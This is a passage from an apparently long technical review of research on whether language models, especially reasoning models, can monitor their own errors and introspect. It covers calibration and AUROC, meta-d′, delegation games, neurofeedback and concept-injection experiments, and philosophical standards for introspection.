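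Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. In the example, 82% of the high-confidence answers and 33% of the low-confidence ones are right. If the model's stated confidence is 82% for the first group and 33% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated. If it is 99% and 90%, the model is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.75 because the answers are ranked in the same order.

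A model that gets 60% of its answers right could state 60% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads users to misinterpret a confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score uninformative.

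### Allowing for skill at the task

AUROC still mixes the two skills, because errors are easier to recognise when the evidence behind one's answers is good. Signal detection theory deals with this by assuming that each answer rests on noisy internal evidence. For true-or-false questions, d′ is the distance between the average evidence for true statements and for false ones, in standard deviations. A model that answers "true" to 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones has

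d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.4) ≈ 0.5

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Answers are safer the further the evidence lies from the dividing line, so an ideal judge would base its confidence on that distance. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge would produce the hit and false-alarm rates that the researchers observed.

Rates of 0.75 and 0.25 correspond to a meta-d′ of about 2.2, if the model favours neither answer. How good that is depends on how well the model does the task:

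| Accuracy on true-or-false questions | d′ | meta-d′ | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 84% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of that evidence is lost. A ratio well above 1 requires information the answers didn't use, such as the result of a later check.

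The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In experiments by Cacioli that Liu and colleagues review, AUROC and meta-d′/d′ ranked the models in opposite orders. The rating scale also matters. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better meta-d′/d′ ratios. Because meta-d′ needs a constrained answer format, most work on reasoning models relies on calibration error and AUROC.

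### What reasoning training changes

The most favourable comparison comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families on six sets of questions, and had each model choose one of ten confidence levels after reasoning. The reasoning models did better on every confidence measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The results for two pairs on TriviaQA, where long reasoning hardly affects accuracy, show what improved:

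| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1-32B (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |

The distilled Qwen model, which learned only by imitating traces, had a third of the calibration error of its ordinary counterpart, but its AUROC was barely higher. On the two sets of factual questions, AUROC rose by less than 0.04 for every reasoning model except GLM-Z1 and Qwen3. Reasoning training thus seems mainly to reduce overconfidence, and only slightly improves the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Qwen3 result needs checking because the tables list identical figures throughout for Qwen3 in thinking mode and QwQ-32B, probably through a copying error. Correct figures would be useful because Qwen3 can answer with or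 without long reasoning using the same weights.

Yoon and colleagues also edited the distilled model's traces and asked for its confidence again. Without any trace, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.689, so writing one did help. Removing alternatives and backtracking lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.837, although calibration error more than doubled. The hedges apparently made the model less confident overall without helping it identify its errors. (GPT-4.1 did the editing, and its own knowledge of the answers may have affected the result.)

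Ordinary models also improved when their prompt included three examples of the distilled model's reasoning. Qwen2.5's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.714 to 0.784, about the same as the distilled model's. If three examples are enough, the model didn't need training on traces to build the underlying ability, which fits the view that such training reuses an ability the model already has.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, dispute that such results show self-knowledge. They asked 20 models to say, before trying each question, whether they could answer it, then checked whether confident models did better than unconfident ones on the same question. The correlation was only 0.037 for general knowledge, and it vanished among models of similar accuracy. In maths it was 0.072, and the effect came mostly from comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones.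 The reasoning models had often solved the problem before stating whether they could. Basing confidence on an attempted solution is sensible, but it doesn't show that a model can assess its reasoning without redoing it.

The same study found that the models' reasoning about their confidence contained signs of trouble, such as hesitation, that their final judgments didn't reflect. On three of six sets of questions, a simple classifier predicted a model's success better than the average of the model's own yes-or-no judgments over 20 attempts. The classifier used superficial features of the question and of that reasoning, including words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On legal questions, its AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's judgments.

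Comparisons of one model before and after training on traces are less favourable. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation on medical reasoning improved a model's accuracy and calibration, but its reasoning steps contained more factual errors. Before distillation, steps with hedging were 24.6 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps without it, and afterwards the difference was 23.1 points. A probe on the hidden states detected errors about equally well in both versions, with an AUROC of about 0.82, though the position of the step and other surface features explained part of the probe's performance. Distillation evidently didn't create the link between hedging and errors, and the amount of hedging hardly rose even though the error rate did.

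Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with and without fine-tuning on traces. They measured how closely the decisiveness of the wording matched internal confidence, which they estimated separately from token probabilities, hidden states and repeated sampling. Reasoning training alone did not improve the match. The three estimates often disagreed, so it is unclear which one the wording should match. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model was about as decisive on legal tasks (0.67 on average) as on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (0.68), although 76% of its answers were right on the legal tasks and 6% on the exam.

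Liu and colleagues review two more negative results. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning and distillation could each reduce type-2 sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, though they tested only digit-manipulation tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did.

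Even high sensitivity may reflect only response length. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), response length alone separated right from wrong answers to competition maths problems with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in eight models. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Yoon and colleagues' highest AUROC for stated confidence was 0.871, also in maths. A model whose confidence fell as its response grew longer could therefore do as well as the best reasoning models, although the two studies used different problems.

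### Length and effort

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 could not control how long it reasoned, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that it could not detect the length of its own traces. Other work in their review found that distilled R1 models keep reliable internal estimates of how far their reasoning has progressed. If R1 resembles the distilled models in this respect, a model can have information in its hidden states without being able to report it. R1's failure with length is not strong evidence about error monitoring, though, because its training never rewarded it for estimating length, and people can notice a slip of the tongue without knowing how many words they have spoken.

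A better test of control is whether a model thinks longer when it is unsure. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) recorded nine models' confidence before and after they reasoned about 100 questions. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, and rose more steadily with the confidence stated afterwards. But low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open models wrote more when they were confident. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models showed some monitoring but used it poorly for control.

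### Answering or delegating

A model may have learned to imitate statements of confidence from text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead uses tests adapted from experiments in which animals could decline hard trials. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions. It can then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. A model with a usable sense of what it knows should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

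Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had failed. He controlled for each question's topic, length and human-rated difficulty, and for some models he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the highest correlation among 17 models between having answered a question correctly before and choosing to answer it rather than delegate was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was no higher for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

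A low score can mean either that a model has a poor internal signal or that it uses a good one badly. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman correlated the decisions with how spread out the probabilities were across the possible answers. The correlation reached nearly 0.5, so decisions followed uncertainty more closely than correctness. It was lower in thinking mode, where the probabilities for final answers were very concentrated and so varied little.

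The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at these. Some hardly delegated even when the teammate had never made a mistake. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

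*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, shows that the raw score is a poor measure of monitoring. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Much of the difference came from delegating too much or too little. When the researchers measured only whether models tended to delegate the questions they had previously answered wrong, most models showed some monitoring ability on both kinds of question.

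### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models can learn to judge their own knowledge better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no judgments about what they know, which improved their type-2 sensitivity. The gain also appeared in the probabilities underlying the judgments. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what such training teaches.

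They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered directly, without written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability that it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

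Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a probe on its final hidden state, to predict how accurate its answers would be before it gave them. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data. Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy on these topics (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Training may not account for all of the change, because the two correlations use different kinds of estimate.

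The overall figure combines two opposite patterns. On unfamiliar medical topics, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions that it almost always got wrong, and never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the science and medical questions, and 0.27 lower in arithmetic.

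In arithmetic, unlike the other subjects, the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The models had practised adding and subtracting one-digit numbers and multiplying by longer ones, and were tested on multiplying by one-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested these models on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Models trained on the other subjects followed consistency in every subject, including arithmetic. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

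The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and to predict accuracy later. In science and medicine, they learned to predict accuracy only for the training questions. The probe might have simply picked up consistency from the nearly finished output, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Predictions still followed consistency, but accuracy's advantage in arithmetic almost disappeared.

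They interpret consistency as first-person information, since it concerns the state of the model's own beliefs, and accuracy tracking as third-person knowledge, like that of an observer who has learned which topics a student is good at. The second interpretation seems well supported. The first needs more caution, because training changed the models so much that they could no longer answer questions. Each had become a predictor of the original model, and its predictions don't show that the original model used its consistency for anything.

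### Errors made with confidence

Consistency helps catch guesses. If a model gives a different product each time it calculates 17 × 4, its answers are probably unreliable. But if it has learned a wrong fact, or misreads a question the same way every time, its answer will be consistent and wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from the model's internal signals, because a firmly held false belief can produce the same signal as a true one.

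This would be a serious limit on "wait". A model that hesitates when its probabilities are spread out would monitor something real and catch many slips, but would miss its most confident mistakes. Written reasoning could help by producing a contradiction, for instance when a second method gives a different total. The experiment did not allow this. However, Ackerman's observation about thinking mode suggests that models often become very certain by the end of their reasoning, and checking consistency at that point would add little information.

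A model's confidence can also fail to drop when evidence conflicts. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.87. Confidence fell by nearly five points when information was missing, but did not fall significantly when the information conflicted.

### What a failure to transfer would mean

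If training on mathematical traces gave a model a general ability to monitor itself, its confidence should also be informative in law or medicine. A failure there would not prove that the model was only imitating doubt in mathematics, because human monitoring may also be specific to a domain. Liu and colleagues note that psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have one general capacity for monitoring or several separate ones. People's confidence also does not simply follow their accuracy. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which confidence in perceptual judgments followed people's self-consistency more closely than their accuracy, although that study defined consistency as the chance of giving the same answer again.

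A lower AUROC in a new domain can also reflect a lack of skill at the task. For example, if an ideal judge gives high confidence to 55% of its answers to true-or-false questions, its AUROC is about 0.73 when its accuracy is 84%, but only 0.56 when its accuracy is 60%, even though it uses all the evidence it has in both cases. Researchers should therefore compare domains using meta-d′/d′, or choose questions on which the model is equally accurate. They should also check calibration separately, since a model may rank its answers well in a new domain but be too confident in all of them.

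Failure to carry over to a new domain would count more heavily against monitoring if confidence followed a cue that happened to work in the training domain. Length is an obvious candidate. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 outside the original domain in all eight models. A probe became less accurate in six of the eight, just as the correctness probes did worse on logic puzzles than on maths. The probability that the models gave to their own text became a better guide to correctness in six.

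Successful transfer to new domains would not show that a model monitors its own reasoning either, because the consistency of its answers also predicts correctness in new domains, yet fails to identify confident errors. The most informative questions are those a model answers the same way almost every time. If it doubted its wrong answers to these questions more often than its right ones, with difficulty and length held equal, its doubt would have to depend on more than consistency.

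## Whether a model reads its own states or only the text before it

When a model catches an error by rereading its trace, another competent reader could have caught it too. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for the stronger claim that a model introspects. The model must have privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an observer could not recover from the text alone. It must also carry out second-order computation, which requires it to represent its own processing. The same conditions apply to the claim that a reasoning model monitors itself rather than merely proofreading its trace.

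### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues express privileged access in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(t; y(t)) is low and I(h(t); y(t)) is high

Let t be the text the model reads, h(t) its hidden states as it reads, and y(t) the label it has to report, such as whether some internal signal is strong or weak. The text should reveal little about the label, while the hidden states should reveal a lot. If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit. When errors are equally common in both directions, a reader who predicts the label correctly 90% of the time gains about 0.53 bits, and one who is right half the time gains none.

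No unaltered model can literally meet this condition, because the text determines the hidden states by a fixed calculation and the hidden states determine the label. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power could work out the label from the text. The condition makes sense only for a reader who lacks one of these, and in practice Singh and colleagues test what a simple classifier can learn from the text.

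Song and colleagues, whose definition already limits the third party's computation, had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition and still fail theirs. A model may guess that its temperature is high because its text looks erratic, but anyone else who reads the text can make the same guess with no more computation.

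A second-order computation has to represent another of the model's states or processes. Privileged access alone is not enough. A model that labels "17 × 4 is 78" as wrong may only be deriving a label from its hidden states, as it does when it classifies a film review. Taking another hidden state as input is not enough either, because every layer of the network does that.

A model can have privileged access to its own behaviour without representing the process that produces it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But as Singh and colleagues explain, a model could succeed by silently working out the response it would give and reading the answer off that. This access is privileged because an observer who has only the prompt can't run the simulation,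 but the model has represented only its response, not how it produces it. Silently recalculating 17 × 4 and comparing the result with the page would be a similar case.

Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a second-order process through separate circuits and distinctive failures. A first-order failure makes the answer wrong, while a failure of only the second-order process leaves the answer right but makes the model's confidence in it wrong. Confidence that tracks accuracy doesn't establish a second-order process, since it can come straight from the evidence behind the answer.

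### Predicting labels made from hidden states

In neurofeedback experiments, researchers ask a model to predict labels they have derived from its own activations. The name comes from a technique in which people watch a live readout of their brain activity and learn to regulate it. Ji-An and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2025, and Singh and colleagues repeated it with Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

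Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person statements, some of which describe a moral violation. For example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is harmless but becomes a violation if "loved" is changed to "hated". They trained a probe to separate the two kinds of statement using the model's hidden states. They then scored new sentences along the probe's direction and sorted the scores into two groups, which became the labels. They showed the model up to 499 labeled sentences in a single prompt and asked it to label others. It did considerably better than chance, which they took as evidence that the model monitors its activations.

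These labels nearly coincide with the moral judgment, so a model that learns from the examples that one label goes with nasty behaviour will do well without using its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defines a direction in the hidden states and gives new sentences scores along it, but that direction no longer corresponds to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

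In another version, the labels come from the direction along which the hidden states vary most, regardless of what that direction represents. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the layer-0 vectors, averaged over the sentence, and it predicted these labels about as well as the model did, and often better. The vocabulary of a sentence is therefore enough to predict where the later layers place it along this direction. Vocabulary was also enough to reproduce much of the signal in Goel and colleagues' planted-error probes.

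These controls remove the evidence for privileged access in the original results. But the relabelled task is so demanding that failing it is only weak evidence that models lack such access altogether. A direction trained on shuffled labels is an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers, which the model may not use for anything. People would not be expected to report an arbitrary combination of firing rates in their brains either. A model might have access only to a few internal quantities that matter for its behaviour, such as its confidence in an answer. The models might also have failed because the original experiment gave them fewer examples than a hidden state has dimensions, which is too few to determine an arbitrary direction. However, accuracy was still low when Singh and colleagues repeated the control on a Qwen model that can read a much longer prompt.

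Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conflicting beliefs. A prompt might state that the artist George Auriol worked in London, although the model has learned that he worked in Paris, and then ask where he worked. To measure how strongly the model represented each answer, they copied its hidden states one at a time into a new prompt, let the model continue, and checked whether the continuation mentioned the answer. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of hidden states, across all layers and all steps of the response, that produce a mention of it. They sorted these values into three levels, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the level.

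Singh and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of a classifier whose only input was the layer-0 vectors for two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London". This input did not show that the prompt contained a conflict.

| Accuracy | Llama 3-70B, learned answer | Llama 3-70B, answer in prompt | Gemma 3-27B, learned answer | Gemma 3-27B, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
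| The model's predictions | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier had an advantage, because it trained on 450 examples and the model saw 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information, and leaves open whether the models relied on them. But there is also very little success here to explain. In two of the four columns, the model did worse than someone who always named the most common level. (The examples were balanced, so the model couldn't tell which level that was, and blind guessing would have scored about 33%.)

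Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have better evidence from a causal intervention. They added a vector for the answer in the prompt, "London" in this example, to the model's hidden states. The model then predicted higher dominance for London and lower dominance for Paris. The text was the same with and without the vector, so the prediction must depend on something inside the model. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction directly from its representations of the two cities, and the added vector changes one of them. Steering a model towards negative sentiment would likewise change how it labels a review, but this wouldn't show that the model monitors its representation of sentiment.

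The same reply applies to steering experiments on backtracking. Cheng and colleagues lowered a model's confidence and it wrote "wait" more often, which showed that an internal state plays a causal role in backtracking. Under the second-order standard, such a role is necessary but not sufficient.

### Reporting an added vector

Concept injection puts something into a model's states that its text doesn't contain. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to targeted neurosurgery. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a series of these experiments, which first appeared in 2025, on Anthropic's Claude models.

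Lindsey requires four things of a self-report. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This influence must not pass through text the model has already written, which excludes cases where a model notices a slip by rereading its trace. The model must also have represented the fact about its state internally before or while putting it into words. This last requirement is close to Singh and colleagues' second-order condition, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that it is met.

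Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector while the model responded, and asked whether it noticed anything. A response counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, where the vector was added about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without a vector, the released Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

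Several controls rule out simple explanations. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". In another control, the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. Random vectors also produced reports, but only at a much greater strength and in only 9 of 100 trials.

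Some of the failures closely resemble a reasoning model's expressions of doubt. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" into a late layer, the model wrote that it detected nothing and began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters". Then it wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported an injected thought. This "wait" followed a real disturbance inside the model, and the report correctly identified it. But the model could have inferred the disturbance from the odd word it had just written, in which case it had no more access to its own state than someone reading the text. A well-placed "wait" in a mathematical trace could likewise depend on either the model's internal state or the text before it.

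Singh and colleagues ask what the model detects when it succeeds without such a clue. It may register only that something is unusual, whether the cause lies in its hidden states or in its input. They therefore added a condition in which they left the hidden states alone and changed the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi". With a choice between "thought injection" and "nothing", two of the open models responded as follows:

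| What the researchers did | Gemma 3-27B reports an injected thought | Llama-3.1-8B reports an injected thought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Added a vector | 11% | 36% |
| Changed the prompt | 49% | 33% |

Gemma reported an injected thought over four times as often after a changed prompt as after a real injection. This result alone is a little unfair to the models, because they could not give the correct answer and an injected thought was arguably the closest description available. Singh and colleagues then added a changed prompt as a third option. Llama-3.1-70B had reproduced Lindsey's result well with two options, but performed near chance with three. When the question was worded differently, it attributed real injections to the vector 40% of the time and to the prompt 38% of the time. It attributed changed prompts to the vector 17% of the time and to the prompt 28% of the time.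 These results lean slightly in the right direction, but they varied widely from concept to concept.

The layer at which the vector is added may also matter. Lindsey's vectors worked best deep in the network, while the best setting for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. At such an early layer, an added vector is not very different from a changed word, and a model could reasonably confuse the two. However, Singh and colleagues also tried much later layers, and they reported the settings that gave the most correct answers. They couldn't test the Claude models because only Anthropic can access their activations. Lindsey did find that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from text at the same positions. It could accurately copy a sentence and also name the unrelated word whose vector he had added while it read that sentence.

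Other work supports the view that models detect an anomaly without recognising what it is. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models can detect an injection but often can't identify the concept, and fall back on common guesses such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the ability in Gemma 3-27B to an anomaly-detecting circuit spread over many parts of the network. Adding one learned vector improved the model's reports by about 75% on new concepts and left most of the underlying computation intact. Models therefore seem to have a signal they often don't report, perhaps because post-training has set a high threshold for claiming to notice anything.

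An anomaly detector would not be introspection in the strong sense, but it could still help a model catch errors. To write "wait" at the right moment, a model only needs to detect that something is wrong, and it can identify the problem afterwards. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the hidden states of a distilled model made it write "wait" somewhat more often, as such a detector would. But the detector would miss mistakes that leave the hidden states looking normal, as many wrong steps probably do.

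In *LLM Introspection*, a review for Eleos AI Research dated 4 December, Shiller (2026) reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He also examined the possibility that models may deny having a mental state because of what they have learned to say about being an AI, regardless of what they detect. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He leaves the question open because outsiders can't examine the most promising models. But since open models produce similar results that can be explained without introspection, he puts the burden of proof on the companies. *Introspection or Entropy* is more definite about open models, arguing that they satisfy neither Lindsey's requirement about written text nor the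 one about internal representation.

Concept injection is relevant to error monitoring because it shows that some models' reports can depend on states that the text doesn't reveal. This dependence appears in a minority of trials, after the researcher has told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

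### Disowning a word

Lindsey's prefill experiment is closer to error monitoring, because the model has to judge something that appears in its own output. The researcher writes a response on the model's behalf, in this example the word "bread", which has nothing to do with the conversation. In its next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 responds that the word was an accident.

Rejecting "bread" as unintended requires no access to hidden states, since any reader can see that the word doesn't belong. Lindsey then kept the text the same but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at positions before the word. With this change, the model accepted the word as intended. He concludes that the model checks its earlier activations to decide whether it was responsible for the output. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it to a lesser degree.

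The pencil example shows how such a mechanism could catch errors. Suppose that after "17 × 4 is" the model gives 68 a probability of 0.95 and 78 a probability of 0.03 (both figures are invented). Models usually sample each word from these probabilities, so 78 will occasionally appear. The hidden states from just before the number still favour 68, and later positions can draw on them. A model that compared those states with the number in the text could detect the error without multiplying again. Someone who read only the text could not tell that 78 had been given a probability of 0.03.

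If the model has instead learned a wrong fact and gives 78 a probability of 0.95, its earlier states agree with the word, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The mechanism would therefore miss confident errors, as a consistency check does, but would catch most planted ones.

The experiment is less clear evidence that the model remembers its intentions. Adding a "bread" vector to earlier positions may make the preceding conversation seem to be about bread, so that the model accepts the word because it fits, as a reader would if the conversation had mentioned bread. One could test this by mentioning bread in the user's message and leaving the activations alone. If the model accepted the word just as readily, it would be judging fit with the context. Singh and colleagues' comparison with tampered input covers only the detection of injected thoughts, so it doesn't settle this. The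 effect also has to be specific to the "bread" vector. If vectors for unrelated words also made the model accept "bread", the experiment would show only that the disturbance made it less critical.

On both readings, the model's verdict depends on something in its earlier states that the text doesn't contain. The researcher put it there, so the verdict meets the condition of privileged access. The process is second-order if the model represents something like "I was not about to say this," which is a judgment about its own earlier processing, rather than "This word doesn't fit," which is a judgment about text.

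The negative results on injected thoughts don't directly apply to the prefill effect. Lindsey found that this effect was most sensitive to an earlier layer than two of the other abilities he tested, so it probably relies on a different mechanism. The effect also concerns whether a model accepts an output as its own, not whether the output is correct, so a model can accept a wrong number that it intended or disown a right one.

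*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a model can consult its earlier states. As a language model writes, it draws on stored results from processing the earlier text. The researchers added concepts to these results in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. By default, the injections barely affected its answers. When the model first received a document explaining how it might have access to these results, it detected 39.9% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. When it received a poetic document instead, it said "yes" 47% of the time without any injection, and less often with one. The earlier states clearly influence the answer, but the framing of the question determines whether an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes", which looks like detection, or less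 likely.

### A lower standard, for people too

Singh and colleagues criticize claims based on an inner-sense theory, which holds that people know their own minds through a mechanism that represents their mental states and is distinct from ordinary thinking. Other theories don't posit such a mechanism. Carruthers (2011) defends the rival view that people infer their own thoughts as they infer other people's. Byrne (2018) argues that people can answer questions about their own attitudes without looking inward. For example, someone who wonders whether they believe it is raining considers the weather.

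Some human evidence supports the inferential theories. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who showed that people often explain their behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it, and Koriat (1997), who found that people judge how well they remember something from shallow cues such as familiarity, without direct access to the memory. Quanta Magazine reports that some theorists consider introspection an elaborate illusion. If people have no inner sense, or rarely use it, requiring one of a language model sets a standard that people may not meet.

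Singh and colleagues reply that people who have recently claimed emergent introspection mean something stronger than self-knowledge by inference. This is a fair answer to those claims, but it has less force against a claim about error monitoring, because we can ask whether a model's doubt depends on an assessment of its reasoning without believing in an inner sense.

A reasoning model's trace is part of its reasoning as well as a report about it, because later steps use the results written in earlier ones, like the figures in a long multiplication on paper. A person who checks those figures is checking their own reasoning, even though anyone else who saw the page could check them too. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define introspection in a way that allows a model to use its own output as evidence about itself. However,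 they don't count a model's description of how it went about its "creative" writing as introspection.

Grace Kind objects in a blog post that a model has no unique relationship to the text in its context. A user can write part of the model's response, or replace it with text from another model. In Kind's example, someone inserts a sober sentence about elephants into the turn of a model running at a high temperature. If the model infers its temperature from that sentence, it will get it wrong.

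The objection matters only when the model is making a judgment about itself. If it concludes from a written line that it was guessing, it will be mistaken whenever someone else wrote the line. Authorship makes no difference to a conclusion such as that 17 × 4 is not 78. Because catching errors this way doesn't depend on who wrote the text, it is reliable, but the model learns little about itself from it.

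How much a reliable error detector amounts to depends on what sets it off and on which standard one applies:

| What prompts the doubt | Inferential standard | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rereads a line and finds it false | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The model's states before the line favoured a different word | Met | Met, unless an equally cheap reader of the text does as well | Open |
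| The model registers that it was guessing, recognises many kinds of guess, and uses this to decide what to check | Met | Met, with the same exception | Supported, though not proved |

A model that caught all its errors by rereading would be monitoring its reasoning on the inferential view, much as people do when they check a draft, but on the other two standards it would only be proofreading. An equally skilled second model could catch the same errors, so the first model's judgment of its own work would have no special value. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, QwQ-32B's recovery rates were nearly equal on its own traces and on those of a much weaker model, as one would expect if it were proofreading.

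### What kind of training the experiments compare

Most of these experiments don't compare a model before and after training on deliberation traces, so they can't show whether such training creates privileged access, improves it or has no effect. Lindsey comes closest, by testing several base models. These models often reported an injected thought when there was none, and none of them correctly identified injections more often than it raised false alarms. Some later stage of training must therefore bring out the ability in Claude. But that training covers much more than long reasoning, including how the model presents itself and what it refuses. Versions of Claude with less training to refuse sometimes had high rates of false alarms.

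Training that directly targets self-report can have large effects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who used lightweight fine-tuning to teach models to detect added vectors. The best detection rate was 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the models correctly named up to 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in their training. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task and reveal nothing about a general capacity. The same concern would apply to a model that learned to write "wait" from deliberation traces, if its error detection worked only on the kinds of mistake found in those traces.

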